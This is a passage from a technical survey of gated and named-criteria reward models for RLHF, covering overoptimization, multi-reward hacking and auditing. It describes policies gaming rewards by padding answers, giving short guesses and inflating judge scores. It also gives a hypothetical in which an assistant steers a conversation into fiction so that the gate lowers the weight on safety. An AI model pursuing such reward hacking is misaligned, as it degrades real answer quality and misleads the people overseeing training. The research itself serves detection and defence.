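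Ten fixed weights are easier to read than a neural network, but they are based on entropy, which does not measure what judges value. A rule that gives every better response a 1 and every worse response a 0 predicts preferences perfectly, yet it has the highest entropy possible with two ratings. A rule that every response passes has zero entropy and would get 41% more weight, although it cannot tell any two responses apart. Li and colleagues offer a theorem to support their method, but it describes a "maximally entropic" rule as one that rates better responses no higher than worse ones, which is not the same as having high entropy. The correlation they found may well hold for other safety rules, but someone would have to check it for each new set of criteria.

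### What a fixed list of criteria leaves out

A more basic objection is that a fixed list of criteria may omit something that matters. In *CARMO*, Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) prove that for any finite list of criteria, there is a reward function that no weighted sum of those criteria can predict better than a constant would.

The proof treats the criteria as directions in a space of functions. With their averages subtracted, n criteria span at most n dimensions. The space of all possible rewards has more dimensions than that, so it contains a reward at right angles to every criterion, which means the reward is uncorrelated with all of them.

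For example, suppose there are two yes-or-no criteria, and a response is equally likely to be helpful and safe, helpful only, safe only, or neither. The true reward is 1 if the two criteria agree and 0 if they differ. The average reward is then 0.5 whether or not a response is helpful, and the same is true of safety, so the best weighted sum predicts 0.5 for every response.

The theorem concerns fixed weights, but it also applies to a gate, because the gate's weights are constant for any one prompt. The same construction therefore works whenever there are at least two more possible responses than criteria. For each such prompt, there is a reward that the criteria do not capture at all.

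This objection is weaker than it first appears. The example's reward is absurd because it values a useless and dangerous answer as highly as a good one, and the theorem gives no reason to think human preferences are similar. Gupta and colleagues say they are explaining how such methods can fail, not refuting their performance in practice. The argument also applies to a black-box model with frozen layers, since its 4,096 hidden-state entries are a finite list too. A black-box model avoids the problem only to the extent that training can change its features.

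Gupta and colleagues instead have a language model write new criteria for each prompt. They only conjecture, informally, that this avoids the problem, because the new criteria could also miss the true reward. On RewardBench, GPT-4o judged more accurately with these criteria than with a standard judging prompt, for example scoring 82.4% rather than 80.4% on Chat Hard. GPT-4's accuracy on Chat Hard fell from 79.9% to 78.0% with the new criteria.

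### Adding an unnamed term

Another way to capture what the criteria miss is to add an unnamed score u(x,y), often called a residual:

r(x,y) = Σ_k w_k(x) c_k(x,y) + u(x,y)

With enough data, this model should be at least as accurate as a black-box one, because it could set every weight to zero and compute the reward from the residual u alone. The drawback is that u can outweigh the named criteria. If the criteria favour response A by 0.07 and u favours response B by 0.10, the model prefers B, and the criteria's contributions cannot explain why.

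A developer can limit the damage by capping the residual. If u can shift a comparison by at most 0.05, the named criteria decide every comparison in which they separate the two responses by more than that. A tighter cap lets the criteria explain more verdicts but loses some accuracy. The accuracy the residual adds also gives an estimate of how much the criteria leave out.

An unrestricted residual u also leaves the criterion weights undetermined. Requiring u to be uncorrelated with the criterion scores among the responses to each prompt would fix this, but any effect that u and the named criteria could both explain would then be attributed to the criteria. For example, if judges like long answers and helpful answers tend to be long, part of the effect of length would appear as a larger weight on helpfulness.

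### How much reward models use the prompt

A gate can improve accuracy only if the prompt contains information that the rest of the model is not already using. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, found that an ordinary reward model used surprisingly little of it. They trained the model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and then deleted more and more of each conversation from the beginning, leaving the response intact:

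| Share of the prompt deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Key parts of some conversations were also rewritten so that a good response no longer fitted. In one case, the reward rose slightly, from 2.87 to 2.95.

The deletion test probably exaggerates the neglect of context. Dou and colleagues found that the information needed to judge a response tends to come near the end of the conversation, so deleting from the beginning often spares the user's latest request. Still, if a model can reach 68.5% with a tenth of the prompt, accuracy on this dataset is a poor test of whether weights change correctly with context.

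A gate reads only the prompt, so it cannot use this shortcut through the response. This may be one reason adding a gate to a frozen black-box model helped ArmoRM so much. But the criterion scores could still depend too little on the prompt.

Black-box models can also learn to use the prompt better. Dou and colleagues had a language model mark the relevant parts of each conversation and trained the reward model to pay more attention to them. On summaries, policies trained with this reward model won 62% of comparisons against policies trained with an ordinary one and lost 29%. On helpfulness, they won 38% and lost 22%, with the rest tied.

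### Where structured models stand now

The original RewardBench no longer distinguishes the best models from one another. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter black-box model INF-ORM scores 95.0 on this benchmark, six points above ArmoRM. The Skywork team had to remove 4,957 pairs from its reward models' training data because they overlapped with the benchmark's prompts.

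ArmoRM's lead was less clear on other tests, even in 2024. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) measured how well reward models separate correct answers from incorrect ones in mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. ArmoRM and InternLM2-7B-reward, a black-box model of similar size, both averaged 0.61 across answers from four language models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

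Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the test harder by using mostly new prompts from real users and asking models to pick the best of four responses, so that guessing gives 25%. Scores fell by about 20 points on average. Among the models they list as the best are:

| Model | Type | Average | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Black-box | 84.1 | 66.3 |
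| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Gated, from Dorka | 76.7 | 37.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Black-box | 76.5 | 41.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Black-box | 75.8 | 40.3 |

ArmoRM is not among the 21 models on the list, where the lowest score is 72.5. Dorka's QRM, which extends ArmoRM's design, is 7.4 points behind the leader. Nearly two thirds of that gap comes from precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. The older black-box model on the same Gemma base is just as weak on these instructions and scores slightly below QRM overall, so the gate and the named criteria are unlikely to be the cause of the gap.

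Differences in training data can easily produce gaps of this size. When Malik and colleagues trained black-box models on Qwen 7B, the average score was 63.7 with one dataset, 64.5 with another, and 73.3 with both. With Llama 8B, the scores were 69.4, 70.5 and 72.8. Comparing a structured model with a black-box model therefore reveals little about the effect of structure unless both were trained on the same data.

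More recent results have not changed the order much. Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a tally that is less reliable because it is compiled automatically, ranks a version of the black-box Skywork-Reward-V2 first on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, and lists 92.1 as the best result on RewardBench 2. Scores on RewardBench 2 are not always comparable, because some researchers leave out part of it. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, excludes the questions with several correct answers. Liu and colleagues tested VRM only on the original RewardBench and UltraFeedback, so it cannot yet be placed in this ranking.

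A few points of benchmark accuracy may make little difference in reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between scores on RewardBench 2 and the quality of answers chosen by best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, however, nine reward models with scores from about 50 to 69 all trained policies to nearly the same level, between 59.5 and 60.7 on a set of standard tasks. Three with higher scores, from 69 to 73, trained policies to only 54.5 to 56.4, apparently because they came from a different language model than the policy did. All of these were black-box models. If the pattern also holds for gated ones, a developer could give up several points of benchmark accuracy in exchange for named criteria without training a worse policy, provided that the reward model and the policy come from the same language model.

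## Whether named criteria resist overoptimization

The classic measurements of overoptimization, in which a policy's score keeps rising while its true quality falls, come from black-box reward models. The scaling laws that Gao and colleagues published in 2023 describe the gain in gold reward under best-of-n sampling as

gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then shrinks. Larger reward models reached higher peaks.

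Reward models with named criteria might resist overoptimization better. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, argue that with such a model the policy has to balance several qualities and cannot maximize the total score by improving helpfulness alone. They assume that a high total requires good scores on several criteria, and that different criteria have different errors. If both assumptions are true, the policy gains little by exploiting an error in one criterion.

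### A large gain can pay for small losses

A weighted sum can be high without good scores on every criterion. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for helpfulness, 0.3 for correctness and 0.2 for safety, and that the helpfulness score wrongly rises when a response is padded with confident text.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
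| Padded, overconfident answer | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.86 |

The padded answer loses 0.06 on correctness and gains 0.20 on helpfulness. If its true helpfulness is 0.4, its true quality is 0.56, so the policy has raised its reward by 0.14 while making its answer worse by 0.16. The correctness score worked properly, but it had too little weight to offset the gain in the helpfulness score.

Limiting the criterion scores would cap the gain, but ArmoRM's formula does not keep them within the 0-to-1 range of the ratings. If the padded answer had a helpfulness score of 1.4, its reward would be 1.06, which is higher than a perfect answer should receive.

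### Errors that criteria share

Averaging over criteria reduces errors only as far as the errors are independent. If K equally weighted criteria each have an error variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

Averaging ten criteria with independent errors reduces the typical error to 32% of a single criterion's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 74%, and adding more criteria cannot reduce it below 71%. These figures are optimistic, because training favors responses on which the errors coincide.

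Criteria within one reward model are likely to share errors, because their scores or labels often have a single source. All 19 of ArmoRM's criterion scores come from the same frozen hidden state, and GPT-4o supplied all ten of CB-RM's labels. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus noise plus a joint bias that entangles preferences for verbosity, sycophancy and responses containing claims about their own quality. If one judge scores every criterion, that bias can affect all the scores.

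*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a policy trained on rubrics whose criteria add up improved its score, but two judges from different model families, who saw the answers without any rubric, preferred the untrained model. One judge preferred it in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all of them. The trained policy's scores rose on criteria that check how much an answer covers and fell on criteria written by physicians, which were not used in training. One answer about a baby with a fever was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of its physician criteria.

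Training the policy also made the judge less reliable. Before training, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers on about a quarter of the physician criteria where an outside judge failed them. After training, it did so on nearly half. The policy had apparently learned to write answers that this family of judges overrates on many criteria at once.

### The SMORM experiments

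Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with SMORM, which adds two kinds of linear output to one language model. The Bradley-Terry loss trains a preference output on comparisons, and a squared-error loss trains several criterion outputs on ratings. Both losses also train the shared language model. The final reward can be the preference output alone, the average of the criterion outputs, or an average of the two.

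In the main test, the language model was Gemma-2B. The 80,000 comparisons came from Skywork's collection, and the ratings came from HelpSteer2, restricted to responses that also appear in the Skywork data. The policy, another copy of Gemma-2B, answered prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback. PPO used 20,000 of these prompts, and evaluation used another 1,000. For best-of-n, n went up to 405, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5. The gold reward came from a seven-billion-parameter model trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

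Zhang and colleagues compared SMORM with two published defences. ODIN trains separate outputs for quality and length, so that the policy can optimize quality alone. GRM makes the reward model keep practising text generation while it learns preferences, which is meant to preserve general features in its hidden states. They also trained a preference model and a criterion model separately and combined their scores. The gold reward behaved as follows:

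| Reward model | Under PPO | Under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Fell | Rose modestly |
| GRM | Rose | Fell |
| Two separate models | Rose steadily | Rose, but less than with a plain preference model |
| SMORM | Rose most | Rose most |

The two separate models did better than ODIN and GRM in both tests. The plain preference model beat the two separate models under best-of-n, so it must also have beaten ODIN and GRM there. Therefore, neither defence helped much on unfamiliar prompts.

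The criterion model made best-of-n worse because it was weak. In a related test, a Gemma-2B criterion model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 55.8 on RewardBench, not far above guessing. Adding such scores to good ones dilutes the good ones. For example, suppose a useful score and an unrelated one have equal spreads. The best of 405 responses by the useful score alone would be about 3.0 standard deviations above average on that score, compared with only about 2.1 for the response chosen by the mean of both.

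Joint training removed this weakness, but how much it helped depended on the base model. On prompts from the same source as the training data, the gold reward under PPO rose and then fell for both the plain model and GRM, but kept rising for SMORM. When Zhang and colleagues built the reward models on the larger Mistral-7B and used unfamiliar prompts again, even the plain model showed no clear overoptimization, though SMORM still did better.

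However, SMORM averages its outputs with the same weights for every prompt, so it is not a varying-coefficient model. Zhang and colleagues did train a gate, but only for a comparison on RewardBench. The preference output also did about as well alone as when it was averaged with the criteria, and a reward that uses only this output is a black box. The benefit therefore seems to come from learning to predict the ratings, which improves the shared hidden states, rather than from adding up named scores.

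### What Theorem 1 assumes

Zhang and colleagues explain the strength of the preference output with a theorem. If r_s is the preference score and r_m the average criterion score, then for every response

r_m ≥ c r_s − ε

for some constants c and ε. A high preference score would thus guarantee a decent criterion average. The proof assumes that hidden states have bounded size, that the training data vary in every direction of the hidden space, and that both sets of outputs have reached their best possible fit. It also assumes that preferred responses tend to have higher ratings, added up over the criteria.

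These assumptions are mostly reasonable, but the conclusion is weak. Both scores are linear functions of a bounded hidden state, so an inequality of this form holds for any c if ε is large enough. The inequality is useful only if ε is small, which the theorem does not show. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1, for example, preference scores of 3 and 2 guarantee only that the criterion averages are at least 0.5 and 0, so the response with the lower preference score may still have the higher criterion average.

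The inequality also relates two outputs of the same model. If a policy finds a response that both outputs score too highly, the theorem still holds while the gold reward falls. The experiments are better evidence for SMORM than the theorem is.

### Accurate rewards that combine badly

Adding rewards together can cause problems even when each one is accurate. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a response under 200 tokens. They mostly used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO divides each score's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation.

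Suppose a response gets a reward of 1 if it is correct or short. A real attempt at a problem that succeeds 90% of the time but is always long gets 0.9 on average, while a short guess always gets 1, even when it is wrong. Li and colleagues prove for a simplified setting that training then converges to the short guess, regardless of the initial policy. The result covers every rule that treats correctness and brevity alike and rewards a response for satisfying just one. It holds even if some responses can satisfy both, provided brevity is easier to achieve than correctness.

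The experiments went much the same way. "Solved" is the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct, and length is in tokens:

| Training reward | Solved, Qwen3-1.7B | Length | Solved, Qwen3-4B | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.0% | 479 | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 328 | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights | 13.8% | 9 | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 20.2% | 40 | 21.3% | 9 |
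| Lower of the two rewards | 14.2% | 9 | 21.9% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 45.3% | 220 | 58.1% | 175 |

Using the lower of the two rewards instead of a weighted sum means that a short wrong answer earns nothing, but so does a long correct solution. The policy therefore probably learned to give short guesses because they are occasionally right.

Even a weight of 0.9 on correctness failed here, and GRPO's scaling helps explain why. If every response in a group is wrong, the rewards are either 0 or 0.1, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that gap as influential as a gap of 1. A gate would not prevent this, even if it gave correctness 90% of the weight on hard problems, because when all the responses are equally wrong, the rest of the reward would still determine which ones training reinforces.

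Li and colleagues' own remedy, in the last row, multiplies the rewards:

reward = correct × (1 + λ × brief) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a wrong answer earns 0. To decide which reward should be the condition, they train briefly on each alone and choose the one that moves the policy least, because shortcuts tend to be responses that the starting model almost never gives. This picked correctness in every setting they tried. They acknowledge that a reward that moves the policy only slightly may still disagree with true quality, and that the method needs a single reward that deserves priority, though safety and correctness might both qualify.

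Other remedies still add the rewards together but change how much each one counts. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that GRPO tends to optimize the rewards with the highest variance and ignore the rest, so it standardizes each reward before adding them. This method solved only 15.1% and 21.7% of problems in Li and colleagues' brevity test. Rubric Dropout, which according to *RubricArmor* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step, also failed in Li and colleagues' three-reward test.

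*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* gives equal weight to rewards for accuracy, format and length when training on mathematics problems. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The paper's remedy, AMRP, adjusts the weights during training, raising them for rewards that lag behind, fluctuate or stop improving. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on three benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with equal weights and 60.7% after training with AMRP.

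Compliance with the format was lower under AMRP, at 70%, than under equal weights, at 94%. Equal weights also improved the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 8.5% to 15.9%, though AMRP raised it to 18.6%. Equal weights may have harmed Qwen3-4B but not DeepSeek-Math-7B because Qwen3-4B was already good at mathematics, so its accuracy had further to fall.

Both studies mainly used automatic checks with a few fixed or slowly changing weights, rather than learned criteria with a gate. A sum with equal weights scores a short wrong answer as highly as a long correct one, so the policies arguably optimized their reward correctly. This is a problem for named criteria too, because a developer can choose accurate criteria and sensible-looking weights and still get a policy that satisfies only the easiest criterion.

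### What a gate changes

A gate that reads only the prompt prevents one form of exploitation, because the response cannot change the weights. If the weights depended on the response, a policy could inflate its score on one criterion and also write the response so that this criterion received more weight.

The gate may also make other exploits easier, because concentrating the weights reduces the benefit of averaging. If the criteria have independent errors of variance σ², the variance of the reward's error is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Ten equal weights reduce the typical error to 32% of a single criterion's, while weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two criteria reduce it only to 76%. The policy can also learn which criterion dominates on each kind of prompt. ArmoRM gave code complexity the largest weight on a request for synonyms, so a policy trained on similar requests would gain reward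 from anything that raised the code complexity score in ordinary text.

In a conversation, the prompt includes the assistant's earlier replies, which can therefore affect the weights. Suppose a user asks about mixing cleaning products, and the gate would give helpfulness a weight of 0.3 and safety a weight of 0.7. The assistant first offers to write the answer as a short story, and the user agrees. The gate now treats the conversation as fiction and swaps the weights. The reward for an answer that scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety rises from 0.62 to 0.78.

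The policy has an incentive to do this only if training credits the earlier reply with the later reward, rather than treating the conversation so far as fixed and scoring just the next reply. Preference data would offer little protection, because comparisons within one conversation never include both the 0.62 and the 0.78.

This risk follows from the design and is not an experimental finding. A black-box reward model could have the same weakness, because its score also depends on the whole conversation. With a gate, a developer could compute the weights from the user's messages alone or fix them after the first message. But users often repeat what an assistant has suggested, and fixed weights would ignore someone who mentions only later that a child will use the product.

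### The closest tests of gated models

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of a gate under optimization. Doing so would require training policies against the same criterion scores, once with gated weights and once with fixed weights, and checking both with a gold reward. VRM's developers trained policies with PPO but compared the finished policies with those from an ordinary reward model.

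The nearest result comes from Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, who used ArmoRM to choose among 8,192 answers from the small language model Phi-3-Mini, a KL divergence of about 8. The figures are percentage gains in accuracy over the model's ordinary answers:

| Reward model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH (harder mathematics) |
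|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-based, 2B | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-based, 3B | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

ArmoRM's choices were still much better than ordinary answers after this much selection, so its errors did not cancel out its benefits. But the smaller Llama-based model gained nearly twice as much on MATH. The results cover only one value of n, so they don't show whether ArmoRM did better with fewer candidates. All three tasks have a right answer, which makes them a weak test of trade-offs between qualities such as helpfulness and safety.

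*DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) tested a related design under even more selection. A router sends each prompt to a model for its type of task, and that model assesses several named capabilities, such as empathy in roleplay. With up to 60,000 candidates, ensembles of ordinary reward models began to overoptimize after about 8,000, while DMoERM's gold reward stayed stable. DMoERM also beat the ensembles under PPO. However, Quan ran these tests only on roleplay, so they did not test the routing. The reward is also not a weighted sum, because a small neural network combines the capability assessments. Like SMORM's, the result supports training on named capabilities, but it doesn't show whether weights that change with the prompt resist overoptimization.

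### Defences for black-box models

Protection from overoptimization does not require named criteria. A common defence is an ensemble, in which several reward models score each response. The combined reward can be the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. If four models give a response 0.9 and a fifth gives it 0.2, using the lowest score discourages the policy from producing it.

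Like criteria, ensemble members help only where their errors differ. The five models in Quan's ensembles had the same training data and differed only in their random starting values and data order. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, and Li and colleagues attribute the remaining hacking to systematic errors that the members share. Ensembles also take a lot of computation to run. One alternative listed in *PIRA* (2025) is to average the parameters of several reward models into one, which avoids most of that computation during policy training.

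Another approach is to select less aggressively. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows if the reward model is imperfect. Their alternative samples a response with probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × max(0, r(x,y) − λ)

where π_ref is the starting policy and λ is a threshold that depends on the prompt and on a chosen level of caution. A response's chance grows only in proportion to its reward above the threshold, so one with an absurdly high score does not automatically win. On GSM8K with the weak OASST model, this turned a 5.6% loss into a gain of 0.9%. With ArmoRM it did better than best-of-n on MATH and MMLU and slightly worse on GSM8K, though all three differences were within the margin of error.

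Two methods from 2026 instead edit v, the list of multipliers in a finished reward model's last layer, to remove its sensitivity to a chosen direction without retraining. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, start with pairs in which a good answer has a flawed counterpart of similar length, for example one without its necessary caveats. They take the pairs on which the model prefers the flawed answer, average the change in hidden state for each type of flaw, and compute

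v_new = v − αPv

where P picks out the part of v that lies along those directions and α sets the strength. Across eight reward models, this raised accuracy on the targeted types of flaw by 21.1 percentage points, and accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench by 2.4 points. These are results on fixed pairs of answers, whereas a policy in training may find flaws that no pair contains.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, did train policies. They learn which directions correspond to named faults such as excessive length, overconfidence and sycophancy, then choose which to remove for each new dataset, using only responses and their scores. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the resulting policies:

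| Policy and reward model | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Trained with original reward model | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Trained with edited reward model | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Trained with original reward model | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Trained with edited reward model | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

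The edits reduced both faults with little or no loss of quality. This result is more direct evidence about optimization than any available for a gated model, but it comes from only two small policies and one reward model.

BiasReducer subtracts named faults, while ArmoRM mostly adds named qualities, and a developer could combine the two. For any one prompt, ArmoRM's reward is also linear in the hidden state. Removing a direction from all 19 criterion outputs would therefore remove it from the reward on every prompt, regardless of the gate's weights. But it would also remove any legitimate use of that direction, such as recognizing when a question needs a long answer.

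## What an auditor can check, compared with black-box models

Developers can only remove a fault from a reward model once someone has found it. An auditor has four main tasks:

1. Find a criterion that counts where it should not, such as code complexity on a request for synonyms.
2. Find a quality that should count but doesn't.
3. Predict how the model will score a new response.
4. Repair a fault without causing others.

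Researchers can plant faults in a reward model, then count the faults auditors find and the false alarms they raise. They can also compare the scores auditors predict with the model's actual scores, and measure the model's accuracy before and after auditors repair it. One reward model is more auditable than another if auditors do these tasks better with it in the same amount of time.

### Auditing a gated model

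The audit starts with a written standard that the model could fail. For example, the standard might require that safety outweigh helpfulness on hazardous requests and medical questions, and that code complexity have no effect when the question is about words.

The auditor then groups prompts by situation. The labels should come from outside the model, because a gate that misclassifies a hazardous request as fiction would otherwise also put it in the wrong group. Another language model can label the prompts, but it makes mistakes. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, compared labels from Llama-3.3-70B with the votes of six people on 200 prompts. The model labelled 43 of 182 prompts as requests for step-by-step instructions when the people voted that they were not, and the reverse never happened. For eight other prompts, the model wrote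 a refusal or a supportive message instead of labels. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, so automatic labelling can lose the prompts that an auditor most wants to check.

Next, the auditor records the weights and contributions for pairs of responses in each group. The figures below are invented, with 95% intervals in brackets. To get the typical contribution, the auditor multiplies the weight by the score difference for each pair, then averages the absolute values.

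| Situation | Prompts | Criterion | Average weight | Typical contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous requests | 300 | Safety | 0.55 (0.53–0.57) | 0.11 (0.10–0.12) |
| | | Helpfulness | 0.30 (0.28–0.32) | 0.06 (0.05–0.07) |
| Medical questions | 12 | Safety | 0.40 (0.25–0.55) | 0.04 (0.02–0.06) |
| | | Helpfulness | 0.30 (0.20–0.40) | 0.03 (0.02–0.04) |
| Questions about words | 40 | Code complexity | 0.20 (0.17–0.23) | 0.03 (0.02–0.04) |

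This model follows the first rule on average and breaks the third. Twelve medical prompts are too few to show whether it follows the second. Averages can hide the cases that matter, so the auditor should also pick out the pairs in which one response is safer and the other more helpful, and count how often the model scores the safer one higher.

The intervals reflect only the choice of prompts. If the developer plans to retrain the gate, the auditor also needs to know how much the weights vary across gates trained on resampled comparisons.

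The table is only useful if the criterion scores measure what their names suggest. To test that, the auditor edits responses to change one quality at a time. *RewardExplainer* (2026) includes prompts for doing this with a language model. One is for finding the exact phrases that show a quality, and another is for making a minimal edit around those phrases to strengthen it. The edit must not fix mistakes or add facts, and the language model returns nothing if no small edit would work.

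Suppose the auditor adds a warning about fumes to an answer to the cleaning question. People who cannot see the model's scores rate the new version 0.4 higher on safety and the same on helpfulness. With a safety weight of 0.7, the auditor predicts that the reward will rise by 0.28, but it rises by only 0.11. The contributions show that safety added 0.14, half of what the auditor expected, and a lower helpfulness score took away 0.03. With a black-box model, the auditor would see the rise of 0.11 but could not separate the two effects.

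The auditor has to predict the reward from people's ratings of the edited response. The weighted sum of the model's own scores would equal the reward exactly, so using them would test only the arithmetic.

Edits can also help an auditor find qualities missing from the criteria. For example, an auditor might notice that privacy is not listed and remove someone's home address from a response. If the reward stays the same, the model ignores privacy in that response. If the reward changes, the contributions show which criterion responded to the edit. This test only works for qualities the auditor thinks of. To find others, the auditor can collect the comparisons on which the model is confidently wrong and look for what the judges' preferred responses have in common.

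Repairs can have side effects even when the weights are visible. ArmoRM's gate outputs sum to one, so removing code complexity's 0.20 on a question about words would raise all the other outputs by a quarter. It would also change the length penalty, which depends on all the outputs. Removing code complexity on every prompt would remove it from coding questions, where it belongs. After a repair, the auditor therefore has to redo the whole table, including the groups the developer did not mean to change.

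### What access each step needs

| The auditor can obtain | This allows |
|---|---|
| Total scores for chosen prompts and responses | Edit tests on any reward model |
| Weights and criterion scores | Tables of contributions, and swapping weights between prompts |
| Training comparisons and hidden states | Retraining the gate on resampled data |
| The model's parameters | Repairs, and tests on components inside the network |

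A developer could offer each criterion's score and weight through an interface without releasing the model's parameters. If the interface returns only total scores, a gated model is also a black box to the auditor.

### Scoring single words

Some methods explain a black-box model's score using only total scores. LIME deletes random words from a response, records how the score changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP averages the effect of adding a word over many combinations of the other words. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) applied both to a reward model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons.

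In one of the two examples, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The preferred response suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead, while the rejected one expresses pleasure that the user is enjoying the alcohol. For the preferred response, SHAP ranks "alcohol" first, with a value of 0.72, while LIME ranks "calm" first. For the rejected response, "drink" and "enjoying" raise the score slightly according to LIME but lower it according to SHAP, so an auditor who used only one method could draw the wrong conclusion.

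Oprea and Bâra conclude that the model responds to supportive, safety-minded framing rather than to isolated keywords. That is plausible, but the methods only score words, and supportive framing is the researchers' interpretation of those scores. Word scores are also badly suited to finding a preference for length. If every word adds 0.001 to the reward, a 300-word response gains 0.3 from its length, but each word's score is negligible.

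These methods can still suggest what to test. If the word "mindfulness" scores highly, an auditor can remove it from many responses and see whether the reward falls. But to learn which qualities matter in which situations, someone has to group the words into qualities and repeat the analysis over many prompts.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a hidden state using a few features from a very large set. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents SARM, a reward model built on such features. The version based on Llama-3 8B has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The reward is a weighted sum of the features' activity. The weights are the same for every prompt, so context affects the score only through the features.

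Nobody chose these features in advance, so they could help an auditor find criteria that no developer would have listed. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature from text that activates it, but these descriptions are only rough guides. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "ethical considerations", but one of its three examples is a stock closing line that invites further questions, so the feature may be rewarding polite endings as well as or instead of ethics.

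Zhang, Shi and colleagues also tested a kind of repair by multiplying one feature's weight by a constant. They chose the feature most closely linked to preferred responses in a set of safety comparisons, then rescored the responses in RewardBench 2. Scores for the good answers to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed.

The second group, however, combined the bad answers to safety prompts with all answers to the other prompts, so the bad answers' scores could also have risen without visibly shifting the overall distribution. If they rose as much as the good answers' scores, the model would still make the same choices. Reporting the scores of good and bad safety answers separately would show whether this happened.

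SARM's features did not reduce its accuracy. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a larger black-box model from Skywork and 66.5 for ArmoRM. With a randomly initialized layer in place of the autoencoder, the score fell to 68.4.

An auditor may not need to read every contribution, which would be slow with up to 192 per response. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimated how much an ideal user could gain from sparse-autoencoder features in an alignment audit. The gain increased with the number of features up to three, then levelled off.

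### Criteria written for each prompt

Criteria that a language model writes for each prompt, as in the CARMO method of Gupta and colleagues, can be much more specific than "helpfulness". But when CARMO compares two responses, the language model may see both before it writes the criteria, so it could pick ones that favour the response it already prefers.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how well generated criteria match human ones. Experts wrote short lists of yes-or-no requirements for 1,147 prompts without seeing the responses. Five methods for generating criteria recovered between 26% and 54% of the human requirements, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human requirement. For an auditor, the missed requirements are a bigger problem than the unmatched criteria. Some of the unmatched criteria may still be reasonable, because three of the methods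 wrote 13 to 15 criteria per prompt and the experts usually wrote four to six requirements.

They also affect the verdicts. The table gives the share of comparisons on which four judges chose the better response:

| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
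| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

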